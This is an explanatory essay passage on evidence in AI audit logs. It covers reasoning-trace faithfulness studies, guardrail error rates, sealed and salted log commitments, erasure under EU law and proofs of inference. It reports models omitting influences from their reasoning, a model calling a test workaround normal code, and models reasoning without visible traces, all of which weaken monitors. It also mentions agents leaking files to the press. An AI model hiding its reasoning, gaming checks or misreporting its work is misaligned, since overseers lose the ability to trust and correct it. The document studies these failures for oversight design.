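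The shop could also use records that other people already hold or could be asked to keep. None covers the whole boots exchange, but together they cover most of it.

| Event | Possible second record |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's own copy of the chat |
| Retrieval | The model provider's copy of the prompt, which contains the review |
| Draft | The model provider's copy of the reply |
| Filter verdict | The filter company's record, if another company runs the filter |
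| Delivered reply | The customer's own copy of the chat |

The provider may delete its copies before the complaint arrives, so the shop would have to arrange for the provider to keep them longer. If the shop runs the filter on its own machines, nobody else has a record of the filter's verdict. An auditor could confirm that the model wrote a slur and that the customer received a refusal, but would have to take the shop's word for what the filter decided in between.

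## Whether reasoning text or structured fields explain a decision better

People could disagree about which part of the record of the boots exchange explains the refusal, even if that record is complete and unaltered. Some would look at the text the model wrote before its draft, and others at the filter's category, its score and the source of the slur. Both kinds of record can be wrong, and researchers have measured how often.

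### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the model's activations represent what the step states and that representation helps to cause the output. A trace is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. Monitorability therefore depends on the observer as well as the text.

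A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful, because predicting behaviour takes less information than explaining it. Suppose the shop's model wrote, "I'll quote the review word for word, since she wants an honest opinion." A reader could predict that the draft would contain the slur. The prediction would be just as good even if the real cause were a line in the system prompt that is missing from the trace. Such a trace can help an operator catch bad drafts, but it may mislead an engineer trying to work out which line of the prompt to change.

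Even when a reasoning step may have influenced the answer, a reader who has the trace can still misjudge whether the answer is correct. Li, Ma and colleagues had an open model look for security flaws in code, and found a pattern in its activations that accompanied its statements that a flaw existed. Removing the pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is borderline evidence that the stated step influenced the answer. Three OpenAI models then judged whether the analyses were correct, using the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Their joint verdict matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53 per cent. Anyone who has AI read a thousand traces, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, should first test the AI on traces that people have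 already judged.

### The hint experiments

The best-known test of faithfulness is a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the traces in that study did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

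Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The test counted only the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces and found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The models acknowledged the answer-key hint in 79.4 per cent of cases, but acknowledged a hint claiming that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5 per cent.

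These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study, 74.8 per cent in Young's and 59 per cent in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard and updates to the model may explain the difference from Anthropic's figure. Rates also depend on the scoring method. On the same answers, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 per cent with one method and 98.9 per cent with a second, which searched for key phrases before consulting other models. A court should therefore be wary of any single percentage given for a model's "faithfulness". Still, in all three tests, R1 left out the hint in at least a quarter of the cases where it mattered.

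The strongest evidence for keeping raw reasoning comes from comparing the traces with the answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so a business that saved only that model's answers would have found no mention of the hints in them.

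*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions with no planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A defender of traces could object that models can often answer a multiple-choice question without reasoning, so the trace may justify an answer the model had already reached. On a harder problem, the model might have to write out the factors that actually determine its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning.

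In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, ran each version of a case many times, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis:

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

Here p_with is the share of answers that are correct when the model has the fact, and p_without is the share that are correct when it doesn't. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the patient's sex and 40 per cent without it, R is 0.2, so at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on her sex. The true share may be higher, because the fact may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it.

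The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the traces weren't justifications of an answer it already had. When the researchers inserted each fact only at the point where the model gave its answer, the facts had only about 7 and 14 per cent of their full effect, so most of their influence had come through the reasoning.

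Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the largest commercial models. Still, in a dispute such as the refused loan, a trace that never mentions the man's nationality would not show that nationality played no part. The regulator would learn more by changing the nationality on the application and running it many times.

Other results are more favourable to traces. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate traces for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems. But a trace could leave out the patient's sex and still have full coverage, if the remaining facts were enough for a doctor to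 reach the diagnosis. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, even though nothing in the test gave the model a reason to hide anything.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its newest flagship model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests that didn't ask Astra to hide anything, Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor might have to work out whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer, which theorem Astra had used, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or everything.

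Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs, which is good evidence for preserving traces. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's for most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty. When the researchers compared longer traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in three tests but remained in two others.

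One of those two used health questions to measure how much a patient's opinion influenced the models. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An investigator should therefore read the final answer as well as the reasoning, even though Young's figures suggest the reasoning usually reveals more.

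The wording of a trace can also mislead. On coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called its own a way around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader who relied on Astra's description would judge the workaround less harshly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra and found up to 80 per cent of reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cyberattacks. It estimated that Astra can solve maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A trace can omit any reasoning that the model can do without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts fear other companies will extend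 an architecture used in Astra until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque.

### Errors in structured fields

A filter's category and score can also be wrong, so doubts about reasoning traces are not enough to favour structured fields. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that detect harmful content, on 5,000 combinations of a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final response. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote, and people settled the cases in which the models could not point to a supporting passage. The table gives the error rates of the models that Wu and colleagues consider the best balanced.

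| Text checked | Guardrail model | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PolyGuard-8B | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| Reasoning trace | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| Final response | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.60% | 14.76% |

Reasoning traces were the hardest texts to classify. On a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, the 18 models averaged 75.75 for prompts, 70.53 for final responses and 66.31 for traces. Replacing a trace with a score is therefore risky, because nobody can correct the score once the shop has deleted the text.

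A filter can also correctly flag a text as harmful but give the wrong reason. When naming the category of a harmful prompt, the best model scored 62.25 on the same scale and the worst scored 7.68. Three families of guardrail models also explained their verdicts, but the overlap between the evidence they cited and the passages annotators had marked scored below 15 out of 100. The shop's entry "hate" is therefore weaker evidence than its entry "block".

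The toxicity source field has a related fault, because all of its values imply that something was toxic. If the filter had mistaken a harmless brand name for a slur, none of them would fit. Even "undetermined" would suggest a harmful text of unknown origin. The operator should add a value for "no harmful content found" and let a person enter it after a review.

A log that holds only the verdict conceals near misses. If the threshold is 0.8, a draft that scores 0.79 goes out to the customer and looks the same in the log as one that scores 0.01. Classifiers also do worse on borderline cases. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, thezvi notes that a classifier caught 20 of 21 severe incidents of misbehaviour but only 69 per cent of a wider set of 63 borderline ones. He compares such classifiers to streetlights, which help you find only the keys that fell under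 them.

A low score may also mean that the classifier measures something else or processed only part of the text. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applied a toxicity classifier to biology answers with different levels of risk, and its scores did not distinguish the levels. Dangerous instructions can be polite, which would explain the result. Truncation could also explain it, because the classifier accepts only 512 tokens, and 1,042 of the 1,736 inputs reached that limit and lost any text beyond it. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. A log entry should therefore record how much text the filter processed.

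Scores from different months may not be comparable. Some guardrails, called probes, read a model's activations instead of its text, so an update to the model can change what their scores mean. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false alarm rate at the same threshold. Updates can also change what measurements of suppressed activation directions mean, so log entries for them need to include the model's version.

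A structured field is only as reliable as its source. If the harness asks the model to choose the reason for its reply from a list, and the model picks "customer request", the result is searchable but still the model's own account. AWS's suggested "decision rationale" field could contain a rule that a program applied or a sentence that the model wrote, so the log should record which.

### A base-rate example

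Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful texts are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 10,000 drafts a month, 100 of them harmful, and the filter has the error rates that the table gives for final responses.

- It flags 89 of the 100 harmful drafts and misses 11.
- It also flags 14.76 per cent of the 9,900 harmless drafts, or about 1,461.
- Of the 1,550 or so flagged drafts, about 6 per cent are harmful.

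In the TRACE test set, where 45 per cent of the responses were harmful, about 83 per cent of the flagged responses would be harmful at the same error rates. The chance that a "block" entry marks a harmful response therefore depends heavily on how common harmful responses are, even when the filter's accuracy stays the same.

The shop would probably do better than this, because the test set includes many prompts designed to get around safeguards, and drafts about shoe sizes rarely resemble hate speech. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter would flag 99 harmless drafts along with the 89 harmful ones. A flag on a customer's message therefore doesn't prove that she was abusive, so a person has to read the message.

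### Ranking the evidence

An investigator can rank the evidence by how it was produced. The ranking below starts with the evidence that is hardest for the system under investigation to get wrong or make up.

| Rank | Evidence | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An effect recorded by another system | The model and its harness did not write it |
| 2 | A deterministic policy verdict | Anyone with the same facts and rule can repeat it |
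| 3 | A classifier score | It can be wrong, but testers can measure how often |
| 4 | The model's reasoning | It comes from the run itself but may leave out real causes |
| 5 | A summary of that reasoning | A second model may have dropped or added something |
| 6 | An explanation requested afterwards | It is new text, written once the outcome is known |

A deterministic verdict is the result of a program applying a fixed rule to recorded facts. It ranks above a classifier score because an auditor can find any error by checking the facts and the rule.

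The case for ranking the trace above its summary rests more on argument than on measurement. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summary may remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. But they tested only activations and raw traces, and left summaries and user-facing explanations for later work. Young's comparison of traces with answers gives some support for ranking explanations last, but nobody had asked those models to explain themselves.

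### Where the ranking fails

The ranking works for questions about what happened, but not for questions about motive. A mail gateway can prove that an agent sent a file to a newspaper, but not why. A policy verdict adds only that the agent broke a rule. In the July 2026 attack, the agents' messages and reasoning, which rank low on this list, showed what the agents believed about their scorer.

The trace's contents are better evidence of motive than its omissions. If an agent writes that it will delete a file to hide a mistake and then deletes the file, the action supports the stated plan. The experiments above show that the absence of such a plan proves little. An innocent reason given by the model also proves little, since Astra's reasoning sometimes gave seemingly independent grounds for answers that a patient's opinion had influenced.

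A high-ranking record can also be wrong because it depends on a faulty lower-ranking one. Comparing a score of 0.93 with a threshold of 0.8 is deterministic, so anyone can confirm that the rule required a block. But a classifier produced the score, and the verdict is no more reliable than that score. An operator who logs only "policy violated" hides this dependence.

An investigator who can read both a trace and a classifier's score for it should also not prefer the score. The score ranks higher because it has a known error rate, but that rate is an average over thousands of texts. A careful reader can usually judge the one text in dispute better than the classifier can.

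### What each record shows about the blocked reply

For the boots complaint, most of the useful evidence is near the top of the ranking.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's copy of the chat; provider's copy of the model call | She asked politely, the model received the review and wrote the slur, and she got the refusal | What the filter decided, and why the model copied the slur |
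| Word match between the draft, the review and her message | The slur is in the draft and the review but not in her message | Whether the model recognised it as a slur |
| Rule that the abuse refusal applies only to customers' own text | The shop broke its rule, if entry 4 correctly names the draft as the text checked | Why the harness chose that refusal |
| Filter's scores | The filter rated the draft as probable hate speech and her message as harmless | Whether either rating is right |
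| Reasoning trace, if available | What the model wrote about the slur or the system prompt before drafting | Influences that the trace doesn't mention |
| Reasoning summary | Roughly what the trace discussed | Exact wording and order |
| Model's explanation after the complaint | A possible cause to test | Whether it was the cause |

The first two rows are enough to clear the customer. They don't rely on a classifier or on reasoning, and a person can confirm them by reading three short texts.

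The shop can't tell from the records why the model copied the slur, so it would have to run the test described earlier, with and without the instruction to quote reviews exactly. Suppose the slur appears in 60 of 100 drafts with the instruction and 15 of 100 without it. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used gives R = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. The instruction would then account for at least three-quarters of the offensive drafts, assuming that the model's other reasons for copying are no stronger when the instruction is present. With only a hundred runs of each kind, the gap of 45 percentage points could be off by about 12 in either direction, but even a gap of 33 points would justify changing the prompt. The test can't show whether the instruction caused the particular draft that the filter blocked for this customer.

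## Checking records without reading everything in them

An auditor could clear the customer with the boots by reading three short texts, but the shop may have good reasons not to hand over all three. The review may identify its author, the draft contains a slur, and the entry for the draft might also include the model's reasoning. If the shop seals each part separately, it can later open one and prove that it belongs to the log while keeping the others sealed.

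### Commitments

A commitment fixes a value now and allows its owner to reveal it later. To commit to a value v, the shop picks a salt s, a fresh random number that it keeps secret, and computes:

c = H(s || v)

The shop puts the hash c in the sealed log and stores the salt s and the value v elsewhere. To open the commitment, it gives an auditor s and v, and she recomputes the hash. If her result equals c, v is the value the shop committed to, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different salt and value with the same hash. Until the shop gives her the salt, she can't work out v from c.

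The salt is essential when a field has few possible values. The toxicity source field has seven, counting "undetermined". If the log held only H(v), anyone could hash all seven and see which one matched. With a random 32-byte salt, a guesser would have to try each value with 2^256 possible salts, which no computer can do. Every field also needs its own salt. If the shop reused one, equal values would give equal commitments, and an auditor who received the salt for one field could guess the others.

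Longer values aren't safe either if they follow a pattern. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), written by developers of a commercial system that approves agents' actions, describes a log that holds a plain SHA-256 hash of each action's full parameters. An auditor who has the right parameters can confirm them exactly, but anyone else who obtains the log can test guesses in the same way. Suppose an agent paid one of 200 known suppliers a whole number of euros up to 10,000 and left the memo blank. An ordinary computer can hash all two million possibilities in seconds. The log also records the size of the parameters in bytes, which would rule out many guesses. A salt would prevent this guessing, but the operator must then keep the salt safe, because nobody can open a commitment whose salt is lost.

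### Opening one entry

Suppose the shop now runs its own model and stores the raw reasoning trace in entry 3, next to the draft. It builds the same Merkle tree over the five entries as before, but each leaf is now a commitment to one entry, made with its own salt. The leaf for the filter entry is L_4 = H(s_4 || entry 4). To show an auditor the filter's verdict, the shop gives her entry 4, the salt s_4 and an inclusion proof (L_3, N_12 and L_5). She computes L_4, combines it with the proof to get a root, and compares that root with the one the witness holds.

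If the roots match, entry 4 was in the log in exactly this form when the witness received the checkpoint. The auditor has read the score of 0.93 and the source, "retrieved document". From entry 3 she has only L_3, which is 32 bytes long and doesn't help her guess the draft or the reasoning.

Even entry 4 contains more than some readers need. The shop can instead commit to each of the nine fields in the completed entry, in a fixed order, and make the leaf a hash of the nine commitments. To reveal only the toxicity source, it would send that value, its salt, the other eight commitments (256 bytes) and the proof of membership. The fixed order stops the shop from passing off one field's value as another's.

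The proof shows that the shop fixed the value before the customer complained, but not that the value was true. If the harness had recorded "retrieved document" for a slur that the customer typed herself, every step of the check would still succeed. To test the value, the auditor would need the review or the customer's own copy of the chat.

The shop also chooses which entries to open, so the auditor might not see a later entry recording that an employee had corrected the source to "user". If the run identifier and type of each entry stay readable, she can ask for every entry from run R-88. The checkpoint gives the number of entries, so she can also count how many remain closed and pick some at random. These checks do not reveal an event that the harness never recorded, a limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for sealed logs in general.

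### Commitments to arguments

The arguments of a tool call are often the most important evidence about an action and also the most private. Racioppi (2026) proposes *Mandato*, a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each call against a mandate, a signed document that authorises the agent to use certain tools within certain limits. The proxy reads the raw arguments to make this check, then logs the sensitive ones only as hash commitments, together with the result for each rule.

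For the agent that emailed the press, such a log could show that the recipient broke a rule without containing the address, which the firm could reveal to an investigator later. This would improve on the AIMS list of audit fields, which omits arguments altogether. But the rule results can give away part of a hidden value. If a payment failed a limit of €500 and passed one of €1,000, a reader knows it was between the two. Racioppi also doesn't say whether the commitments have salts, which a log of payments or email addresses would need. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi gives targets for its speed and completeness but no measurements.

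*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a system in which even the service that approves an action does not receive all of its raw arguments. The customer's software hashes the full arguments but sends only what the rules require, such as the domain of an email address instead of the whole address. In the developers' reference set of 19 fields, 11 reach the service unchanged, six arrive in reduced form and two, an email subject and a payment memo, are never sent. Because the hash covers the originals, the operator can later change which fields it hides without invalidating old entries. However, the service can't check the hash, so the customer's software could hash one recipient and email another, and the log would still verify.

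### Redaction before and after sealing

Agent logs also collect secrets that nobody meant to record. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 102,233 records from 45 sessions with a coding agent and found strings that looked like credentials, such as access tokens and password assignments, in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Only 44 of these records were people's prompts, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were its tool arguments, so the agent had spread secrets well beyond where people typed them. Most of the matches are uncertain, because only 208 fitted a strict token format, and those came from five distinct tokens. All the sessions took place on one author's workstation, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere, but one working token in a log is enough to allow a break-in.

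Soei is also the name of the researchers' system, which turns such records into a hash-chained ledger. Its software removes content before writing anything. The ledger contained none of the credential-like strings, which is unsurprising because it stores no messages, commands or file contents. A shop that logged this way would have kept the slur out of its records, but it could not have used those records to show where the slur came from.

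Filters that remove only the sensitive part of a text keep more evidence but make mistakes. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a filter meant to replace identifiers in file paths, which let "patient-record-778812" through because the number was attached to ordinary words. The developers fixed this by dropping file names entirely, so their customers can no longer write rules about particular files. In *The Reasoning Trace Privacy Problem*, Pan describes a voice agent whose debugging records held complete credit card numbers for three weeks, although the displayed transcript was correctly redacted. Pan advises removing personal data when the software writes a record, because cleaning up later means finding every copy.

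If an operator redacts a record before sealing it, the seal covers the redacted text, and an auditor can't tell what the operator took out. With redactable signatures, an older cryptographic method, the operator signs the full record, and someone can later remove parts of it while the rest still verifies. But by then the secret has passed through every system that handled the full record. A commitment is usually the better compromise, because the log never contains the value and an auditor can still check it.

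| Method | What stays in the log | Can an auditor check the removed value? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact before sealing | A placeholder | No | The operator removes something an investigator needs |
| Commit, and store the value elsewhere | The commitment | Yes, while the value and salt exist | Someone breaks into the other store |
| Redact after sealing | The remaining parts | Only if someone kept the original | Earlier copies still hold the value |
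| Crypto-erasure | Unreadable data or an empty slot | No | A copy of the key or the data survives |

Even passwords and tokens, which seem the easiest things to remove completely, can be evidence. After the July 2026 attack, matching credentials linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's. A log can store a salted commitment to each credential instead of the credential itself. An investigator who has the salt and a suspect token can then test for a match, but a thief who steals only the log can't recover the token.

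### Crypto-erasure

Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so an operator who must erase data needs a way to do it without breaking the chain. Crypto-erasure encrypts the data, leaves the ciphertext in place and destroys the key. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses the term for a slightly different procedure. aiAuthZ is a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and adds each decision to a hash chain. It encrypts messages, arguments and results in separate columns, and the chain covers only the decisions and hashes of the content. When a record passes its retention period, the gateway empties the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction as a new entry. The chain still verifies because none of the data it covers has changed.

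As Kodathala describes it, the gateway deletes the ciphertext and keeps the key, so anyone with the key can still read a message if an old backup holds its ciphertext. Destroying the key would make every copy unreadable at once, but the gateway protects all its records with one master key, so every other record would become unreadable too. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key but computes those keys from a master secret. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the system can compute it again. To erase one customer's data, an operator needs an independent random key for each customer or record, and must keep those keys out of long-lived backups.

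The hashes that remain are a second weakness. Kodathala mentions no salt for them, so anyone who guesses a short erased message could confirm the guess. A salted commitment would prevent this, provided the operator destroys the salt along with the message. The rest of the row may still identify the customer. An entry recording that a filter blocked a draft in session S-41 can be linked to her as long as the shop keeps a list linking sessions to customers.

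### Retention and erasure under EU law

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers of high-risk systems and deployers (organisations that use them, such as banks) to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override it. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. They cover event logs, and neither article mentions reasoning traces, so an operator can't cite either article as a general reason to keep every trace.

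Article 5 of the GDPR, however, allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data only as long as it needs it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging is a form of processing under the GDPR, and advises organisations to keep erased data out of their logs and to set an expiry date for old ones. Even logs that provide evidence of compliance can breach the rules. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for recording too much about erasure requests in its logs.

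Article 17 lets an organisation keep data that it must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the two laws conflict less than they appear to. If the man who was refused a loan asks his bank to erase its record of the decision after three months, the bank can cite the six-month minimum. After six months it needs another reason, and a possible lawsuit may be one. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) recommends keeping only the records needed to reconstruct a loss, for periods tied to the deadlines for bringing claims, and writing down the legal basis when designing the system. Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years, which could justify keeping the loan decision much longer than the AI Act requires. The shop has a weaker case, because its assistant is probably not a high-risk system and few people sue over a refused question about boots. A few months would be easier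 to defend than several years.

How much the operator must erase depends on whether a hash is still personal data. The April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, treat hashed and encrypted personal data as personal data in principle. They also discuss commitments as a way to reduce the problem, since a suitable commitment reveals nothing once the organisation has deleted the original value and the secret that opens the commitment. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same pseudonymised data can be personal data for an organisation able to identify the person but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so.

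On this reasoning, the commitment to the customer's message is personal data for the shop while the shop holds the message and salt. It probably stops being personal data when the shop destroys both, if nothing else in the entry points to her. A witness who has only a 32-byte root for the whole log very likely holds no personal data about her at any stage. Operators who plan to rely on this reasoning should still document it, because neither the guidelines nor the judgment dealt with an agent's audit trail.

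### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can overrule a deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that the logs might contain evidence. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days of users deleting them. The order required it to keep those chats, though most of the users had no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations.

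The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores no content. Crypto-erasure would not have protected the other users, because a judge who can forbid deleting chats can also forbid destroying their keys. An operator that wants to keep a promise of deletion should therefore collect less and delete on time, before any dispute begins. People who favour keeping raw reasoning for investigators also have to accept that others may read it.

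### Who may open what

Sealing entries and fields separately allows each reader to have different access to the same log. The shop might set the following rules.

| Reader | Ordinary access | Further access | Who decides on further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her message's score, the source of the slur and the reply she received | Other personal data about her | The shop; a data protection authority if she complains |
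| Operator's staff | Structured fields for all runs | Drafts and reviews, for a stated reason | A second employee |
| Outside auditor | Entry types and run identifiers, and any structured field with its proof | Drafts and reasoning from runs she selects | Terms agreed before any incident |
| Court | None | Whatever it lawfully orders, including keys | The court |

The auditor's terms are worth settling early. OpenAI agreed the scope of METR's investigation only after the attack, when it had an obvious interest in the result. Pan recommends strict access controls and short retention for full reasoning traces, and structured data for everyday work, which matches the second row.

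Encryption keys can enforce these rules. In Agent Flight Recorder, an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't compute the other keys from those three. This works only while the operator controls which keys it hands over. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the key for a batch, for example through a subpoena, can read every event in it. Independent keys would let a court order the release of a single record, though the court could still demand every record.

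Every time someone opens a record, the system should add an entry to the chain stating which record it was, who opened it, when and why, and who approved it. The customer could then learn whether anyone had read her conversation, and an auditor could notice an employee who opened hundreds of traces without a complaint to investigate. The entry shouldn't copy what the reader saw, or the log of readers would become another store of private data. An administrator who holds both the encrypted data and the keys can read the data without leaving an entry. The shop can prevent this by having another team or company run the key service, which should release a key only after recording the request.

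### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide some evidence that a program produced the value it recorded, which commitments can't show. The processor runs the program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, measures the program's code and signs the measurement. If the shop ran its filter this way, an auditor could confirm, without seeing the draft, that filter v7 produced the score of 0.93.

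Since 2024, Apple has used this technology for some of its AI features. Before a user's device sends anything to the servers running those features, the servers must prove to it that their software is on a public list. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced joint research on tools to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. Both projects mainly aim to keep data secret, but the same signed measurement can support an audit.

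The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the manufacturer must protect its root keys, its firmware must be sound, and the chip must resist attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. A signed measurement also covers only the program, so it doesn't show whether the harness outside the protected area sent the filter the right text.

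### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that its committed model produced a certain answer, while keeping the model's reasoning hidden. The reader would not need to trust any hardware. Until recently, this was feasible only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are much faster, as the table shows. The figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

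| System | Model | Reported performance | Proof size | Hides private data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | 8 MiB | Intended, but Song's proof of this is unfinished |

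FlashProve shows that a zero-knowledge proof is possible for Maverick, a model with several hundred billion parameters, although the model uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Its proofs cover less than an auditor would want. By default, each proof checks a single token, the most likely one to follow a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. A stricter setting checks every token of a reply but accepts tokens other than the most likely one. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that models normally use to choose tokens. It would also accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

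Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is affordable for a disputed loan but not for every question about boots. Each proof leaks information about the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public. Sable's longest reported run, 16,384 tokens, is also shorter than the 20,000-token reasoning trace in the loan example.

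Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round their results in ways that vary between runs. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version and the ordinary model agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3 per cent of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because a proof about that version doesn't guarantee anything about the ordinary model's answers.

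Song's system tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the model's normal calculations. Its proofs also cover hidden prompts and reasoning. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every response without being detected. Song considers this acceptable because the cheating that saves the most money, such as switching to a smaller model, affects nearly all of the computation.

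Sampling could also reduce the computation needed for routine recording. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the activations from a run in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens only a path of neurons through the network. The provider could commit to every run and open only the disputed ones. Each opening discloses some of the model's weights and activations, and it gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it is only a spot check.

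None of these proofs would show that a reasoning trace gives the real cause of an answer. Song's first version also excludes reasoning summaries and the outputs of outside classifiers, because other models produce them. An auditor of the boots exchange would particularly want proof of the classifier's output, because no other company can confirm it if the shop runs the classifier itself. Such a classifier is usually much smaller than the model whose drafts it checks, so proving its output should take far less computation than proving the reply.
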